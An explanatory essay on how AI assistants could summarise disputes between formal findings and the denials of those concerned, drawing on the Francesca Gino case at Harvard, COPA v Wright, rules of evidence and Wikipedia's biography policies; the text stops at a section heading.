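# How an AI assistant should summarise a dispute between a formal finding and the rebuttals of the person it concerns

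## The problem and the Harvard case of Francesca Gino

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up other people. A recruiter or a student might ask "Who is Francesca Gino?" or "Did Francesca Gino fake her data?" Gino is a behavioural scientist who studied dishonesty. Harvard Business School (HBS) found that she had committed research misconduct, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the misconduct. The user probably wants an answer of three or four sentences. The assistant's developer has to decide in advance, for many such cases, what the assistant should state as fact, what it should attribute to a named party and what it should leave out.

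The documents an AI assistant has to summarise are lopsided. A court or misconduct panel reaches its conclusion once, writes it up in legal or technical prose, and often keeps it confidential. Byrne (2024), in *Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino*, pointed out that Harvard had never released a misconduct investigation report before the one on Gino came out in March 2024, and that the school's policy classed such reports as confidential personnel documents. The person concerned, however, can keep rebutting the finding for years on a website, in letters to colleagues, in legal briefs and on podcasts.

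None of that is improper, unlike paying for a campaign to bury a conviction in search results, as Jeffrey Epstein did. Panels do get things wrong, and someone wrongly condemned has more reason than anyone to publish at length. Gino also had a reason for answering late. According to Byrne's *Taking Off The Gag* (2025), HBS investigated her under a policy that allowed her two advisers and barred her from discussing the case with anyone else, on pain of sanctions up to dismissal. So the amount of denial is poor evidence of either guilt or innocence.

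### How text reaches an answer

Text gets into an assistant's answer by two routes. One is training, which happens before release. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. This leaves the model with an imprecise memory of the text. It tends to retain claims that many pages repeat, but it usually cannot trace a claim to its page, and its memory ends at the date when the developer stopped collecting text.

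The other route is retrieval, in which an assistant fetches documents, usually through a search engine, and gives them to the model that writes the answer. Retrieval can keep the answer current and lets the assistant name its sources, but the model often receives only a few passages from a few pages.

The HBS report suits neither route well. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) gives its length as 1,288 pages, and it is online as a single PDF. A web page where the accused person explains in plain English what went wrong is short and repeats their name often, so a search for the name will probably find it more easily. The finding against Gino is long, and her accusers have written a good deal too, so her case is lopsided more in the number and readability of the documents than in the word count.

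One AI summary of the Gino case drew only on material defending her, so it would have been one-sided however well the tool worked. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who believes Gino innocent, made nine podcast episodes about the case. In May 2026 he gave the transcripts to NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies, and released the resulting audio summary as a bonus episode. In the episode notes to his podcast, *The Law, such as it is*, he called it "a powerful summary of the case". Two days later he issued a second version, marked "Corrected", which ran 44 minutes, up from 26.

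### Four terms

A formal finding is a conclusion of fact by a body with the authority to make it, such as a court, a regulator or a misconduct panel. The HBS committee's conclusion about Gino's data is a formal finding. A judge's ruling that Harvard kept to its contract with her addresses a different question, and much of the confusion in summaries of this case comes from conflating the two.

An interested party is anyone who gains or loses by what people believe about the dispute. That includes Gino, Harvard, and the three professors behind Data Colada, the blog that accused her. Gino sued both Harvard and the professors.

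A self-published source is one that its author publishes without an independent editor or reviewer. Gino's website and Data Colada are both self-published. The label describes how a text was published, and a self-published page can be accurate.

An independent source has no stake in the dispute and has done its own checking, which is the harder condition to meet. A reporter who describes a court order after reading it has checked the order, but printing a lawyer's account of a spreadsheet does not count as checking the spreadsheet. In the Gino case, most people who have examined the data files in detail were accusers, friends of the accused, or experts hired by one of the parties.

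### The case from 2021 to December 2026

*Battling in Court and on Campus* (Parker, Song and Yuan, 2023) reports that in June 2023 Data Colada's three professors, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, published four posts detailing alleged misconduct by Gino in four papers. Gino had written the papers, dated 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, with co-authors. The professors had first contacted HBS in 2021, in July according to Byrne, or in the autumn according to Isaac in *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino*. Srikant Datar, the dean of HBS, opened an inquiry in October 2021, and the school told Gino about it on 27 October.

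A full investigation followed in 2022. Datar appointed three HBS professors, Teresa Amabile (chair), Robert Kaplan and Shawn Cole. They interviewed Gino and six of her collaborators and had an outside firm examine the files. In March 2023 they concluded "by a preponderance of the evidence" (that is, more likely than not) that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" on all five allegations before them. One member dissented in part because they thought the evidence was insufficient on the charge that Gino had misdescribed a study's procedure in the 2012 paper.

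Gino had offered the committee two explanations: honest mistakes, probably by research assistants, or tampering by someone with a grudge. The committee found no persuasive evidence for either. As Byrne noted, it also recorded that every witness said they had never doubted the data. It recommended that Datar consider putting Gino on unpaid leave and taking steps to dismiss her.

Datar went further and, on 13 June 2023, put Gino on unpaid leave for two years, barred her from campus and took away her named professorship (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino’s Best Case Against The Harvard Business School*). In August she sued Harvard, Datar and the three bloggers for $25 million, alleging defamation, breach of contract and sex discrimination, among other things. At the end of September she wrote to her colleagues that she was "breaking from the silence" and launching a website with her own analyses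 (letter reproduced in Poets&Quants, 2023, *Francesca Gino’s Letter To Her Harvard Business School Colleagues*).

The lawsuit also led to the public release of the committee's report. Harvard filed the report in court and asked to make it public. The New Yorker and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which has a page on the case titled *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, applied to unseal it in November 2023. Gino's lawyers objected that the report was one-sided and that she had had no chance to contest it in court. Judge Myong Joun ordered its release in March 2024.

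On 11 September 2024 Joun dismissed the defamation claims, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. According to Flaherty (2026), in *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*, the claims failed because Gino is a public figure and had not shown that her accusers acted with malice. Malice concerns what the accusers knew or believed when they wrote, so the dismissal did not settle whether they were right about the data. The contract claim went forward.

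Harvard meanwhile ran a separate proceeding over her tenure, before a hearing committee. Lessig, who wrote her appeal, says this committee had to find "clear and convincing" evidence of misconduct, a stricter test than the 2023 committee had applied. It found against her. The revocation of her tenure became public on 25 May 2025, when *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reported it. *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026) noted that Harvard had not revoked any professor's tenure since it formalised its modern tenure rules eight decades earlier. An assistant that knows only of the 2023 report therefore misses a second formal finding, made by another body in the same university, that agrees in substance with the first.

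In July 2025 Gino filed a 91-page amended complaint with exhibits by Lessig and Gary Pisano, a former senior associate dean of HBS, who both argued that the evidence did not support the findings. The next month Harvard countersued her for defamation. It alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset to clear herself, which she denies (Byrne, 2025, *Claiming Francesca Gino Falsified Evidence, Harvard Sues Her For Defamation*).

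On 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims, which cancelled a trial set for 7 December. He wrote that no reasonable jury could find that Harvard had revoked her tenure "dishonestly or without a reasonable basis". *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he also stressed he was not deciding whether Gino had committed research misconduct. A summary would therefore be wrong to say that a court confirmed that Gino falsified data. It could accurately say that no court has found this, but that would mislead readers unless it also mentioned the two Harvard findings.

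An assistant can also go wrong by relying on old documents. When Judge Joun let the contract claim proceed in 2024, he wrote that the sanctions on Gino amounted to "removal of her tenure status". In November 2026 he held that they had not ended her tenured appointment early. Both statements are on the web, and an assistant that retrieves only the earlier one will present a view he has abandoned as his current one.

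In late November Gino asked Joun to reconsider the contract claim, or else to send the question to the highest Massachusetts court or allow an immediate appeal. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, reported on 30 November that there was still no final judgment in the case. Harvard's defamation counterclaim and its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed were both pending. The court expected to hold a hearing before ruling on the sanctions.

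### Denials, arguments and supporters

Some of what Gino and her lawyers have published is bare denial. In August 2023 she wrote on LinkedIn, in a post quoted by the Press Herald, that she had "never, ever falsified data", and her lawyer called the investigation "a charade". A fair summary records that she denies the finding, but nobody can test the denial, and repeating it adds no information.

Other parts make claims that a reader with the files could check. The fullest set is in Lessig's exhibit, which disputes the hearing committee's findings and which Byrne printed at length. On the 2012 paper, the committee compared an early data file with a later one and held Gino responsible for the differences. Lessig answers that the early file was unfinished, because it covers 98 participants while Gino's payment receipts show 101, the number in the later file. The committee said she had not provided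 the receipts, but Lessig says they are in the record.

For the 2015 paper, the committee counted 154 changed values. According to Lessig, Gino and an Excel expert showed that one accidental swap of a block of cells and two accidental copies would produce exactly those changes. If that holds, it is a real result, and anyone with the two files can repeat it. Lessig then argues that a cheat would have had almost no chance of changing the same cells. This argument is much weaker because it assumes that a cheat would pick cells at random. Someone who moved the block on purpose would leave the same pattern as someone who moved it by mistake. Lessig also seems to have made a mistake in the figures. He says that 48% of the changes did not help the paper, which is 74 of the 154, but then asks why Gino would have made 80 such changes.

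The dispute over the 2020 paper is about what happened on 24 January 2020. The committee concluded that Gino opened the raw survey file that day and saved an altered version hours later, with 1,066 values changed. Lessig replies that the forensic experts on both sides thought she had pasted the data in from another file, and that a research assistant testified that they had cleaned the data earlier. Gino was still making the argument about the experts in November 2026. If it is right, the committee's timeline is wrong, but the changed values still need an explanation. Simmons, who compared the raw file with the published one, argued that the alterations produced the published result and called Gino's main explanation "extremely implausible".

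Another argument concerns time limits. Harvard's policy generally allows the investigation of allegations up to six years old, and three of the four papers were older. According to the memorandum that Chavez and Devine Guzmán described, the university's research integrity officer conceded the papers' age but treated them as timely because Gino had cited them more recently. Readers can check this argument against the policy's wording, but it bears on whether Harvard should have investigated those papers and hardly at all on whether anyone altered the data.

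One checkable claim Gino made has led to a new accusation against her. On 1 October 2023 she wrote on her website that HBS had used the wrong dataset and that she had found the correct one, which matched the published results. Harvard says she fabricated the file. In *Metadata Falsificada*, Simonsohn (2026) went through the report of Julian Ackert, a forensic analyst hired by Harvard. Ackert found the file on a 2024 copy of her laptop. A 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents. Excel's record gave the last save as 23 September 2023, while the laptop's file system gave July 2010, and Ackert concluded that someone had backdated the file by hand. The laptop's log showed that the file came from a USB drive on 23 September 2023. The evidence is detailed and looks bad for Gino, but it comes from an expert Harvard paid, as reported by a blogger she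 had sued, and the court has not yet ruled on it. Gino has since taken the post down but has not withdrawn the claim.

Several of Gino's supporters have ties to her that a summary should mention if it cites them. Lessig is her friend, advised her as a lawyer during the proceedings, and wrote the appeal. Pisano was one of her two permitted advisers during the investigation. Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager and HBS graduate who says he believes her, has helped pay her legal costs, as Ethier reported. Seven tenured HBS professors have also attacked the dean's handling of the matter, but they wrote anonymously, so outsiders can't tell what ties they have. These ties don't refute anyone's arguments, and whether there are 101 receipts doesn't depend on who counts them. But given Lessig's ties to Gino, "a Harvard law professor has debunked the charges" is a poor description of what he wrote.

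An assistant could handle this material in at least five ways. The simplest is to report the formal finding as fact until a body with the authority to overturn it does so. A second is to do as Wikipedia's editors do, following independent coverage and giving each side space in proportion to its prominence there. A third is to include the accused's reply wherever the accusation appears, as many journalists and some legal systems require. A fourth, found mainly in data protection law, is to give some findings less prominence as they age, or to leave the person's name out of the summary. A fifth is to weigh the evidence itself, including receipts and spreadsheets, and tell the user how strong it is.

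## The view that the formal finding should decide

On this view, an assistant should state the formal finding as fact, add that the person disputes it, and change its answer only if a body with the power to overturn the finding does so. It should use the person's website, letters and podcasts only as evidence that the person denies the finding.

The argument for this view is that a hearing tests claims. The accused gets notice of the charge and can prepare an answer. Each side has to hand over documents, including ones that hurt its case. Opposing counsel questions the witnesses, who can't choose which questions to take. The judge gives reasons, so anyone can look for mistakes in them, and a higher court can correct those mistakes. Claims on a personal website or an accuser's blog don't go through any of these steps, so under this view Data Colada's posts have no more standing than Gino's.

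Another argument for this view is that disputes have to end somewhere. If every new denial reopened the question, the answer would depend on who was still writing. That is a good reason not to start again with each new post, but it does little to show that the finding is correct. A court has to finish because someone must pay or go to prison, whereas an assistant can leave a question open with little harm. The case for letting the finding decide therefore rests mostly on the procedure that produced it.

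### COPA v Wright

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, began claiming publicly in late 2015 or early 2016 that he was Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous person or group who published the October 2008 paper describing Bitcoin. He sued people who said he was lying and threatened others with copyright claims. In 2021 the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group whose members he had threatened, asked the High Court in London to declare that he was not Satoshi.

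The judge, James Mellor, announced the result on 14 March 2024 and published his reasons in May. In *COPA v Wright Judgment*, Mellor (2024) called the evidence against Wright's claim "overwhelming". He declared that Wright had not written the Bitcoin paper, used the pseudonym between 2008 and 2011, created the system or written the first versions of its software.

Most of the evidence concerned the drafts, emails and files Wright relied on, which appeared to show him working on Bitcoin before the paper came out. Wright's own lawyers estimated that the first report by COPA's forensic expert could support forgery allegations against as many as 400 documents. Mellor limited how many allegations COPA could pursue, to keep the trial manageable. He found that COPA had proved all 47 that remained, and held that Wright had lied to the court "extensively and repeatedly".

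Disclosure and cross-examination can test an answer that could go unchallenged on a website. For example, counsel showed Wright an email in which he had called a bank card "my old credit card". Wright replied that it was a debit card and that it had been cancelled in 2005. Counsel then produced a statement for the card from August and September 2008, with a credit limit of $30,000, and a garden centre's receipt for a payment in May 2009. Both came from papers that Wright himself had disclosed. He said his wife must have used the card.

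Small details exposed other forgeries. Wright produced emails supposedly sent by a company agent in Nairobi, but their time zone matched Britain's. Four related invoices, created on different dates over two years, all had "Invoive" in the file name. Mellor concluded that Wright had sent the emails to himself.

Wright had ample opportunity to respond. He made 15 witness statements, one of them 246 pages long, and gave evidence on nine days. The court adopted adjustments for his autism that experts on both sides had agreed. The judge, Mellor, expected Wright to accuse him of misunderstanding the technology, and replied in advance that the Court of Appeal could detect and correct any errors. The judgment is 231 pages long, not counting its appendix.

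Mellor recorded in July 2024 that, at the hearing on what orders should follow, Wright did not oppose a ban on lawsuits based on his being Satoshi. His side said he did not intend to bring any. He objected, on free-expression grounds, to wider orders that would have stopped him from repeating the claim and made him delete earlier statements of it. According to CryptoSlate's *Craig Wright ordered to pin COPA loss on social media*, Mellor refused the wider orders but made Wright post notices of the ruling on his website, X and Slack for three months. Wright therefore remained free to publish a claim that the judge had found to be a lie, and assistants will continue to retrieve it.

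*Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Dr Craig Steven Wright* (Mellor, 2025) describes what came next. Now without lawyers, Wright sought permission to appeal with 89 pages of grounds and a 413-page written argument. The documents showed signs of coming from ChatGPT and contained false references to legal authorities. In October 2024 he filed a new claim for more than £900 billion. In November Lord Justice Arnold refused permission to appeal, calling the application "totally without merit". He wrote that Mellor had "leant over backwards" to give Wright a fair trial (quoted in Protos, *Craig Wright COPA appeal rejected by UK court as meritless*). In December Mellor found Wright in contempt of court for the new claim and gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence. In March 2025 he barred Wright for three years from starting any claim without a judge's permission.

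This is about the strongest example for the view. An assistant can say flatly that Wright did not invent Bitcoin and that he forged documents to support his claim, name the court, and give his denial half a sentence, despite the 413 pages.

### How the law treats earlier findings

The same judgment poses a difficulty for this view, because Mellor would not rely on other judges' earlier assessments of Wright's honesty, including one by a judge in Florida. He treated an earlier judgment as conclusive about its own existence, date and legal effects, and as evidence of what had happened in that case, but not as evidence that the earlier judge had got the facts right.

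Mellor was applying *Hollington v Hewthorn*, a 1943 English Court of Appeal decision. A magistrates' court had convicted a driver of careless driving, and the people suing him for negligence over the same collision wanted to use the conviction as evidence. The Court of Appeal refused to admit it. According to HSF Kramer's *High Court decisions on admissibility of opinion evidence* (2013), it treated the criminal court's conclusion as an "irrelevant" opinion. Curtis's *A reminder of the limits of earlier factual findings in subsequent proceedings* (2026) gives the principle that the judge hearing a case should decide all its issues, however distinguished or thorough the earlier decision-maker was.

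The rule that a High Court judge can't rely on another judge's findings makes sense because the second judge is about to hear the evidence. That reason doesn't apply when someone asks an assistant about Wright, since neither of them will hear any witnesses. They have to choose between an opinion formed after a hearing and opinions formed without one.

Parliament reversed the rule for convictions. Under section 11 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1968*, a party to a civil case can use a conviction by a UK court to prove that the convicted person committed the offence, whether they pleaded guilty or went to trial. The court then takes the person to have committed it "unless the contrary is proved", which puts the burden on whoever disputes it. Under section 13, if someone sues for libel or slander and the case depends on whether they committed a crime, a conviction is conclusive proof that they did.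 Both sections cover only a "subsisting" conviction, so a conviction quashed on appeal no longer counts.

Civil and official findings remained under the old rule, though courts and Parliament have made exceptions. HSF Kramer noted that the House of Lords agreed the report of the Bingham inquiry into the collapse of the bank BCCI would be inadmissible. Curtis described a 2026 case in which a High Court judge excluded the findings of an employment tribunal and of the tribunal above it. But in 2014 the Court of Appeal allowed into evidence the official report on a fatal plane crash, which it described as "authoritative, independent, prompt and detailed" in a passage quoted by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2014). The statute text in Better Regulation's *175 Evidence* (2024) goes further, as it now allows a civil court's finding that someone engaged in "infringing conduct" to serve as evidence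 that they did. A 2014 note in the Cambridge Law Journal, *The Ghost of the Rule in Hollington v Hewthorn*, suggested in its title that what remains of the rule should be removed.

American law gives earlier findings more weight. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(22) lets a party use a final conviction to prove any fact essential to it, provided the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison and the conviction followed a trial or a guilty plea. A conviction based on a plea of no contest, in which the defendant accepts punishment without admitting guilt, doesn't qualify. A party can use a conviction while an appeal is pending, but the other side may mention the appeal.

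Under Rule 803(8), a party in a civil case can use a public office's factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the opponent shows that the findings are untrustworthy. The committee that drafted the rule suggested looking at how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had a motive to slant the result. The English court praised similar qualities in the plane-crash report. The rule would not cover the Harvard Business School report, because a private university is not a public office.

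A formal finding has its strongest effect through issue preclusion, the doctrine that someone who has contested an issue in court and lost may not contest it again in a later case. The US financial regulator sued Parklane Hosiery, and after a four-day trial a federal judge found that the company had misled its shareholders about a merger. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let Leo Shore, a shareholder with a separate lawsuit, hold the company to that finding even though he had taken no part in the regulator's case.

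The test was whether Parklane had a full and fair opportunity to contest the issue the first time. The Court said it would be unfair to hold a defendant to an earlier loss if, for example, the stakes had been too small to justify a serious defence, other judgments had gone the defendant's way, or the second case offered procedures that could easily change the result. None of these applied to Parklane, which had strong reasons to contest the regulator's case. The doctrine also requires that the parties actually contested the issue and that the first judgment depended on it. A default judgment, which a court enters because the defendant never responded, therefore usually doesn't prevent the defendant from contesting the same issues in a later case.

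### A graded list

English and American law differ on many points here, but both give the most weight to criminal convictions, and in both it matters whether the losing party had a real chance to contest the finding. An assistant could use the same considerations to decide how much of a finding to state in its own voice.

| Type of finding | What the assistant may state as fact | Accurate wording |
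|---|---|---|
| Contested conviction, upheld on appeal | The person committed the crime | "stole the money and was convicted of theft" |
| Guilty plea | The person committed the crime they admitted, and no other | "pleaded guilty to" |
| Contested civil judgment | The court made the finding; also the underlying fact, if the trial turned on it and no appeal remains | "found liable for", "the court found that" |
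| Regulator's or panel's finding | The body made the finding | "found by a university panel to have" |
| Default judgment | The court entered judgment and the person did not defend the claim | "lost by default" |
| Settlement without admission | The parties settled, on whatever terms are public | "settled without admitting wrongdoing" |

The second row is the most debatable. Section 11 treats guilty pleas and trial verdicts alike, and a guilty plea is strong evidence because it is an admission. But nobody cross-examines the witnesses when a defendant pleads guilty, and some plead guilty because they fear a longer sentence after a trial. A plea of no contest needs its own wording, "pleaded no contest".

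"Guilty" and "convicted" are the wrong words for a civil judgment. The usual standard of proof is only "more likely than not", and the court may have decided something other than what the user wants to know. Wright won a libel case against Peter McCormack, an online commentator who had called his claim to be Satoshi dishonest. According to Mellor, McCormack had dropped the defence that this was true because he could not afford it. The trial dealt with the harm to Wright's reputation, and the judge found that Wright had been dishonest about that too and awarded him only nominal damages. It would be accurate to write that Wright won a libel case against a man who denied he was Satoshi, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the court had found he was Satoshi.

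Findings by panels and regulators should rank lower because people can often contest them afresh. The legal case index *Hollington v F Hewthorne and Co Limited* records a 2006 dispute in which one solicitor wanted to rely on a finding of professional misconduct against another. The Court of Appeal held that the second solicitor could continue to assert his innocence without abusing the legal process. An assistant that wrote "he committed professional misconduct", without saying who had found this, would treat as settled a question that the court had left him free to argue.

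Default judgments can be misleading evidence, and Wright also had one. In June 2021 he won a copyright claim over the Bitcoin paper against the anonymous operator of the website bitcoin.org, known as Cobra, who would have had to reveal their identity to defend it. The High Court's order in *Wright v Cobra* (2021) required the site to carry a notice stating that the claim "was not defended". An assistant that told users in 2022 that a court had found Wright to be the paper's author would have been badly wrong. Mellor set the judgment aside in 2024 because Wright had obtained it by fraud, but the notice's wording had been accurate throughout.

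A settlement shows even less about who was right, since people with good defences settle to avoid legal costs. American courts don't let a party use a settlement to prove the claim it settled (Rule 408).

If an appeal is pending, the assistant should say so in the same sentence as the finding. If an appeal court has overturned the finding, the assistant should say that first, or leave the matter out if nobody would be asking about it without the finding.

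### Bodies with different procedures

The main objection to this view is that formal findings come from bodies with very different procedures. Wright faced an independent judge in open court, with more than 1,100 people following by remote link. He could question the other side's witnesses and make it disclose documents. Three professors at Gino's own school made the first finding against her, working in confidence. If an assistant treats the two findings alike, it gives the committee's finding more authority than its procedure justifies.

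The graded list deals with part of this. Under it, the assistant can say in its own voice that Wright forged documents, but it can say only that a Harvard committee found misconduct by Gino.

The list is much less help with differences between findings in the same row. Harvard's second committee had to meet a stricter standard of proof than its first, yet both are university panels. A conviction by a court that takes instructions from the government still counts as a conviction, but it may deserve less trust than a careful accident report. So the assistant should start from a finding's position on the list, then adjust for the answers to the questions suggested for Rule 803(8). For Harvard the answers are mixed, because outsiders examined the files but both committees belonged to a university with its own reputation to protect.

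This adjustment takes some judgement, but far less than weighing the evidence would. An assistant can usually find out whether there was a hearing and who sat on the panel, but will find it much harder to work out whether someone moved a block of spreadsheet cells by accident.

The list also can't help when a body followed a good procedure and still got the answer wrong. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and an assistant that waits for an official reversal will repeat the mistake until one comes, which may take decades. How much this matters depends on how often such errors happen.

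### The resulting summary of the Gino case

A version of the view without grades would have the assistant write "Gino committed research misconduct" in its own voice. With the grades, it names the bodies that found this and limits the federal ruling to the question the judge decided. It leaves out Lessig's arguments about receipts and copied cells, since no body with the power to overturn the findings has accepted them:

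> Francesca Gino is a behavioural scientist and former Harvard Business School professor. A committee at the school found in 2023 that she had committed research misconduct, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after a second university committee also found against her. She denies the misconduct. In November 2026 a federal judge rejected her remaining claims against Harvard, without deciding whether she had falsified data.

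## Wikipedia's rule of following independent coverage

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have spent 25 years writing about people who dispute findings about them, and their approach is to stay out of the dispute. They look for what newspapers, books and journals with no stake in the matter have published, and give each view space in proportion to its prominence there, which they call due weight. An editor writing about Gino wouldn't decide whether she altered her data or defer to Harvard's committees. An assistant could follow the same rule by checking what independent sources report about Gino and how much room they give to each part of the story.

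This rule gives a formal finding no authority of its own. Mellor's judgment against Craig Wright belongs in an article because newspapers covered it, and it would matter much less if they had ignored it. The rule can also help the accused. No court or panel has accepted Lessig's argument about the 101 payment receipts, but it could still belong in a summary if enough independent outlets took it seriously.

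### The rules on living people

Due weight applies to every article. Wikipedia also has a stricter policy on living people, called "Biographies of living persons", which editors wrote after a prankster used the site in 2005 to link an innocent journalist, John Seigenthaler, to the Kennedy assassinations. They revise it often, but in May 2024 it required them to remove any contentious claim about a living person at once if it lacked a good source, even if the claim was flattering. Anyone who wanted to restore the claim had to justify it.

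Wikipedia's policy is to include an allegation against a public figure if several independent sources document it, even if the person dislikes it, and otherwise to leave it out. In the policy's example, a politician denies an affair that major newspapers have reported. The article should say that the politician was alleged to have had the affair, not that it happened.

Editors may use what people publish about themselves, for example on a personal website or in a press release, but only under five conditions:

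1. The material is "not unduly self-serving".
2. It makes no claims about third parties.
3. It makes no claims about events that don't directly concern the person.
4. Nobody can reasonably doubt that it is authentic.
5. The article doesn't rely mainly on such material.

Nobody doubts that Gino's website is hers. But her two explanations, mistakes by assistants and tampering by someone else, are claims about third parties, so an editor couldn't cite her website for them. The condition about self-serving material is vaguer, because the policy doesn't define "unduly". A statement that she has never falsified data serves her interests, but editors could disagree about whether it does so unduly.

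The policy restricts Data Colada, the blog run by Gino's accusers, more than it restricts her own site. Editors may never use a self-published source about a living person unless that person wrote or published it, and there is no exception for experts. The three professors who run Data Colada had examined the files closely, but editors still can't cite their posts about Gino. Editors can include the accusations in her article only by citing a newspaper or journal that reported them.

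The policy also forbids editors to use "trial transcripts and other court records" to support a claim about a living person, although they may use a record to add detail once a reliable secondary source has discussed it. The Signpost (2023), Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, described how this rule affected the novelist Emily St. John Mandel, who had divorced in 2022. Someone, presumably Mandel, asked editors to update her article and gave them the number of the court record. An editor refused, saying that Wikipedia should not be the first place to publish such information. Mandel then asked on Twitter for a journalist to interview her, and Slate's interview gave editors a source they could cite.

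The ban has a sensible purpose, even though it looks silly when nobody doubts the fact. A transcript contains whatever each side alleged, and a volunteer who picks out a few lines can make almost anything look established. A volunteer can also easily find a court record for a different person with the same name.

The drawback is that editors depend on reporters to get legal details right. The HBS report is itself a court filing, so an editor can't simply summarise it. An editor also can't use Judge Joun's ruling as the only source for what he decided, so if reporters left out the limits he put on it, an article could miss them too. An assistant would do better to use the exception more freely than most editors do. It could rely on independent coverage to decide whether a ruling is worth mentioning, then check its sentence against the ruling itself.

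Editors must also presume that someone accused of a crime is innocent until a court convicts them. If the accused isn't a public figure, editors must "seriously consider" leaving the accusation out. The presumption affects article titles too. *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* (2026) gives the example of Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent shot dead in January 2026. Her article is titled "Killing of Renée Good" and will keep that title unless there is a criminal conviction.

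This rule is little help in Gino's case. Nobody has charged her with a crime, so there is no conviction to wait for, and the policy has no equivalent rule for findings by university panels or regulators. Editors have to rely on due weight and check how newspapers worded the finding. The graded list of findings would give an assistant more guidance.

If courts reach results that seem to conflict and neither overrules the other, editors must "include sufficient explanatory information". For example, a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury held him liable for the same deaths in 1997. An article would mislead readers if it gave only one verdict, and confuse them if it gave both without explaining that a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than civil liability.

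The decisions about Gino need the same kind of explanation. They only seem to conflict, because the judge and the Harvard committees answered different questions.

### The argument over bare denials

Mandy Rice-Davies was a witness at a London trial in 1963, during the Profumo affair, a sex scandal involving a British government minister. When told that Lord Astor denied having had an affair with her, she replied, "Well he would, wouldn't he?" Wikipedia editors have written two opposing essays about that remark. These essays are opinion pieces and don't bind anyone, but editors often cite them in arguments.

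The essay *Mandy Rice-Davies applies* argues that an article needn't mention a public figure's denial if the only thing to report is that they deny it. Guilty people deny things as readily as innocent ones, so the denial doesn't help a reader tell whether the person is guilty. If a reliable source has checked the denial or discussed its credibility, editors can report that.

Wikipedia's essay *Mandy Rice-Davies does not apply*, published in November 2022, replies that readers who see no denial will assume there wasn't one. It cites the linguistic researcher Jack Bilmes, who wrote in 1988 that people most often take a missing denial to mean the accusation is true. Newspaper readers are especially likely to assume this because they are used to seeing denials in print. The essay also disputes the premise that everyone denies everything. A white nationalist, asked in court what he did for a living,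 answered, "I do a racist podcast." The essay also says that about 94% of criminal defendants in the United States don't contest the charges.

The essay points out that a denial takes up very few words. If an article looks too favourable to the accused, editors can shorten the denial or say more about the allegation, rather than remove the denial. The essay adds that an editor who cuts a denial that reliable newspapers printed is replacing the newspapers' judgement with their own, which due weight is supposed to prevent.

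Both essays have a point. A bare denial is poor evidence of innocence, but it tells the reader that the person hasn't confessed, and someone deciding whether to hire them would want to know that. An assistant can report it in three words, "She denies this." The case for including a denial is weaker after a conviction. According to the second essay, the policy doesn't require editors to report one at that point.

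This argument also affected the policy itself. In 2022 the policy required editors to report denials while respecting due weight and "avoiding false balance", which means making two claims look equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Editors who removed denials often gave false balance as their reason. A formal request for comment on the disputed clause, open to any editor, ended in December 2022. By May 2024 the clause was gone, and the policy read, "If the subject has denied such allegations, their denial(s) should be reported too." The editors who wanted a plain duty to report denials seem to have won. The change probably matters less than one would expect from the quarrel, because due weight still limits how much space a denial gets.

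Wikipedia's essay *Avoid self-descriptions*, by contrast, rejects the common argument that an article about a controversial subject must include the subject's own account. It would allow one only where reliable independent sources give it weight. Gino's denial easily passes that test because reporters routinely mention it. A denial that appears only on the person's own website is a harder case. An assistant should probably still record it, in half a sentence that names the website, because the user may otherwise think the person has accepted the finding.

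### People who want to edit their own page

In summer 2026 Anna Delvey, who had posed as a German heiress and whose crimes inspired the Netflix series *Inventing Anna*, started what she called a "Wikiwar". According to SAN's *Should Anna Delvey be allowed to edit her own Wikipedia page?* (2026), she complained that anonymous editors wouldn't let her change her article or respond to her paragraphs about her "own moral integrity". She wanted editors to have to prove who they were, and complained that chatbots answered questions about her with "in large part just Wikipedia recited back in a different font".

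Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline strongly discourages people from directly editing articles in which they have a stake. They should disclose the stake and propose changes on the article's talk page for other editors to consider. They may still fix very obvious errors about themselves. The biographies of living persons noticeboard, where editors discuss disputed articles, also carries a reminder that a subject's edits may be welcome in some cases.

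Under the living persons policy, anyone in a significant dispute with a person should also not edit that person's biography, so Simonsohn, like Gino herself, should not edit the article about Gino. These rules depend partly on editors' honesty, and people working for Jeffrey Epstein and for public relations clients have evaded them by editing covertly.

Chatbots draw on Wikipedia, as Delvey says and SAN confirmed, but this is a poor argument for letting her write the article. If she could add her paragraphs about her integrity, chatbots would repeat those too, and users would not know that she had written them.

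She has a better case about mistakes. Someone who finds an error on Wikipedia can raise it on the talk page, where everyone can see the reply, but there is no talk page for a chatbot's answer. Correcting the article will help when the assistant next retrieves it, but may not change what the model learned in training. A developer who relies on Wikipedia's text therefore ought to retrieve the current version for questions about living people.

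### How well the rule works

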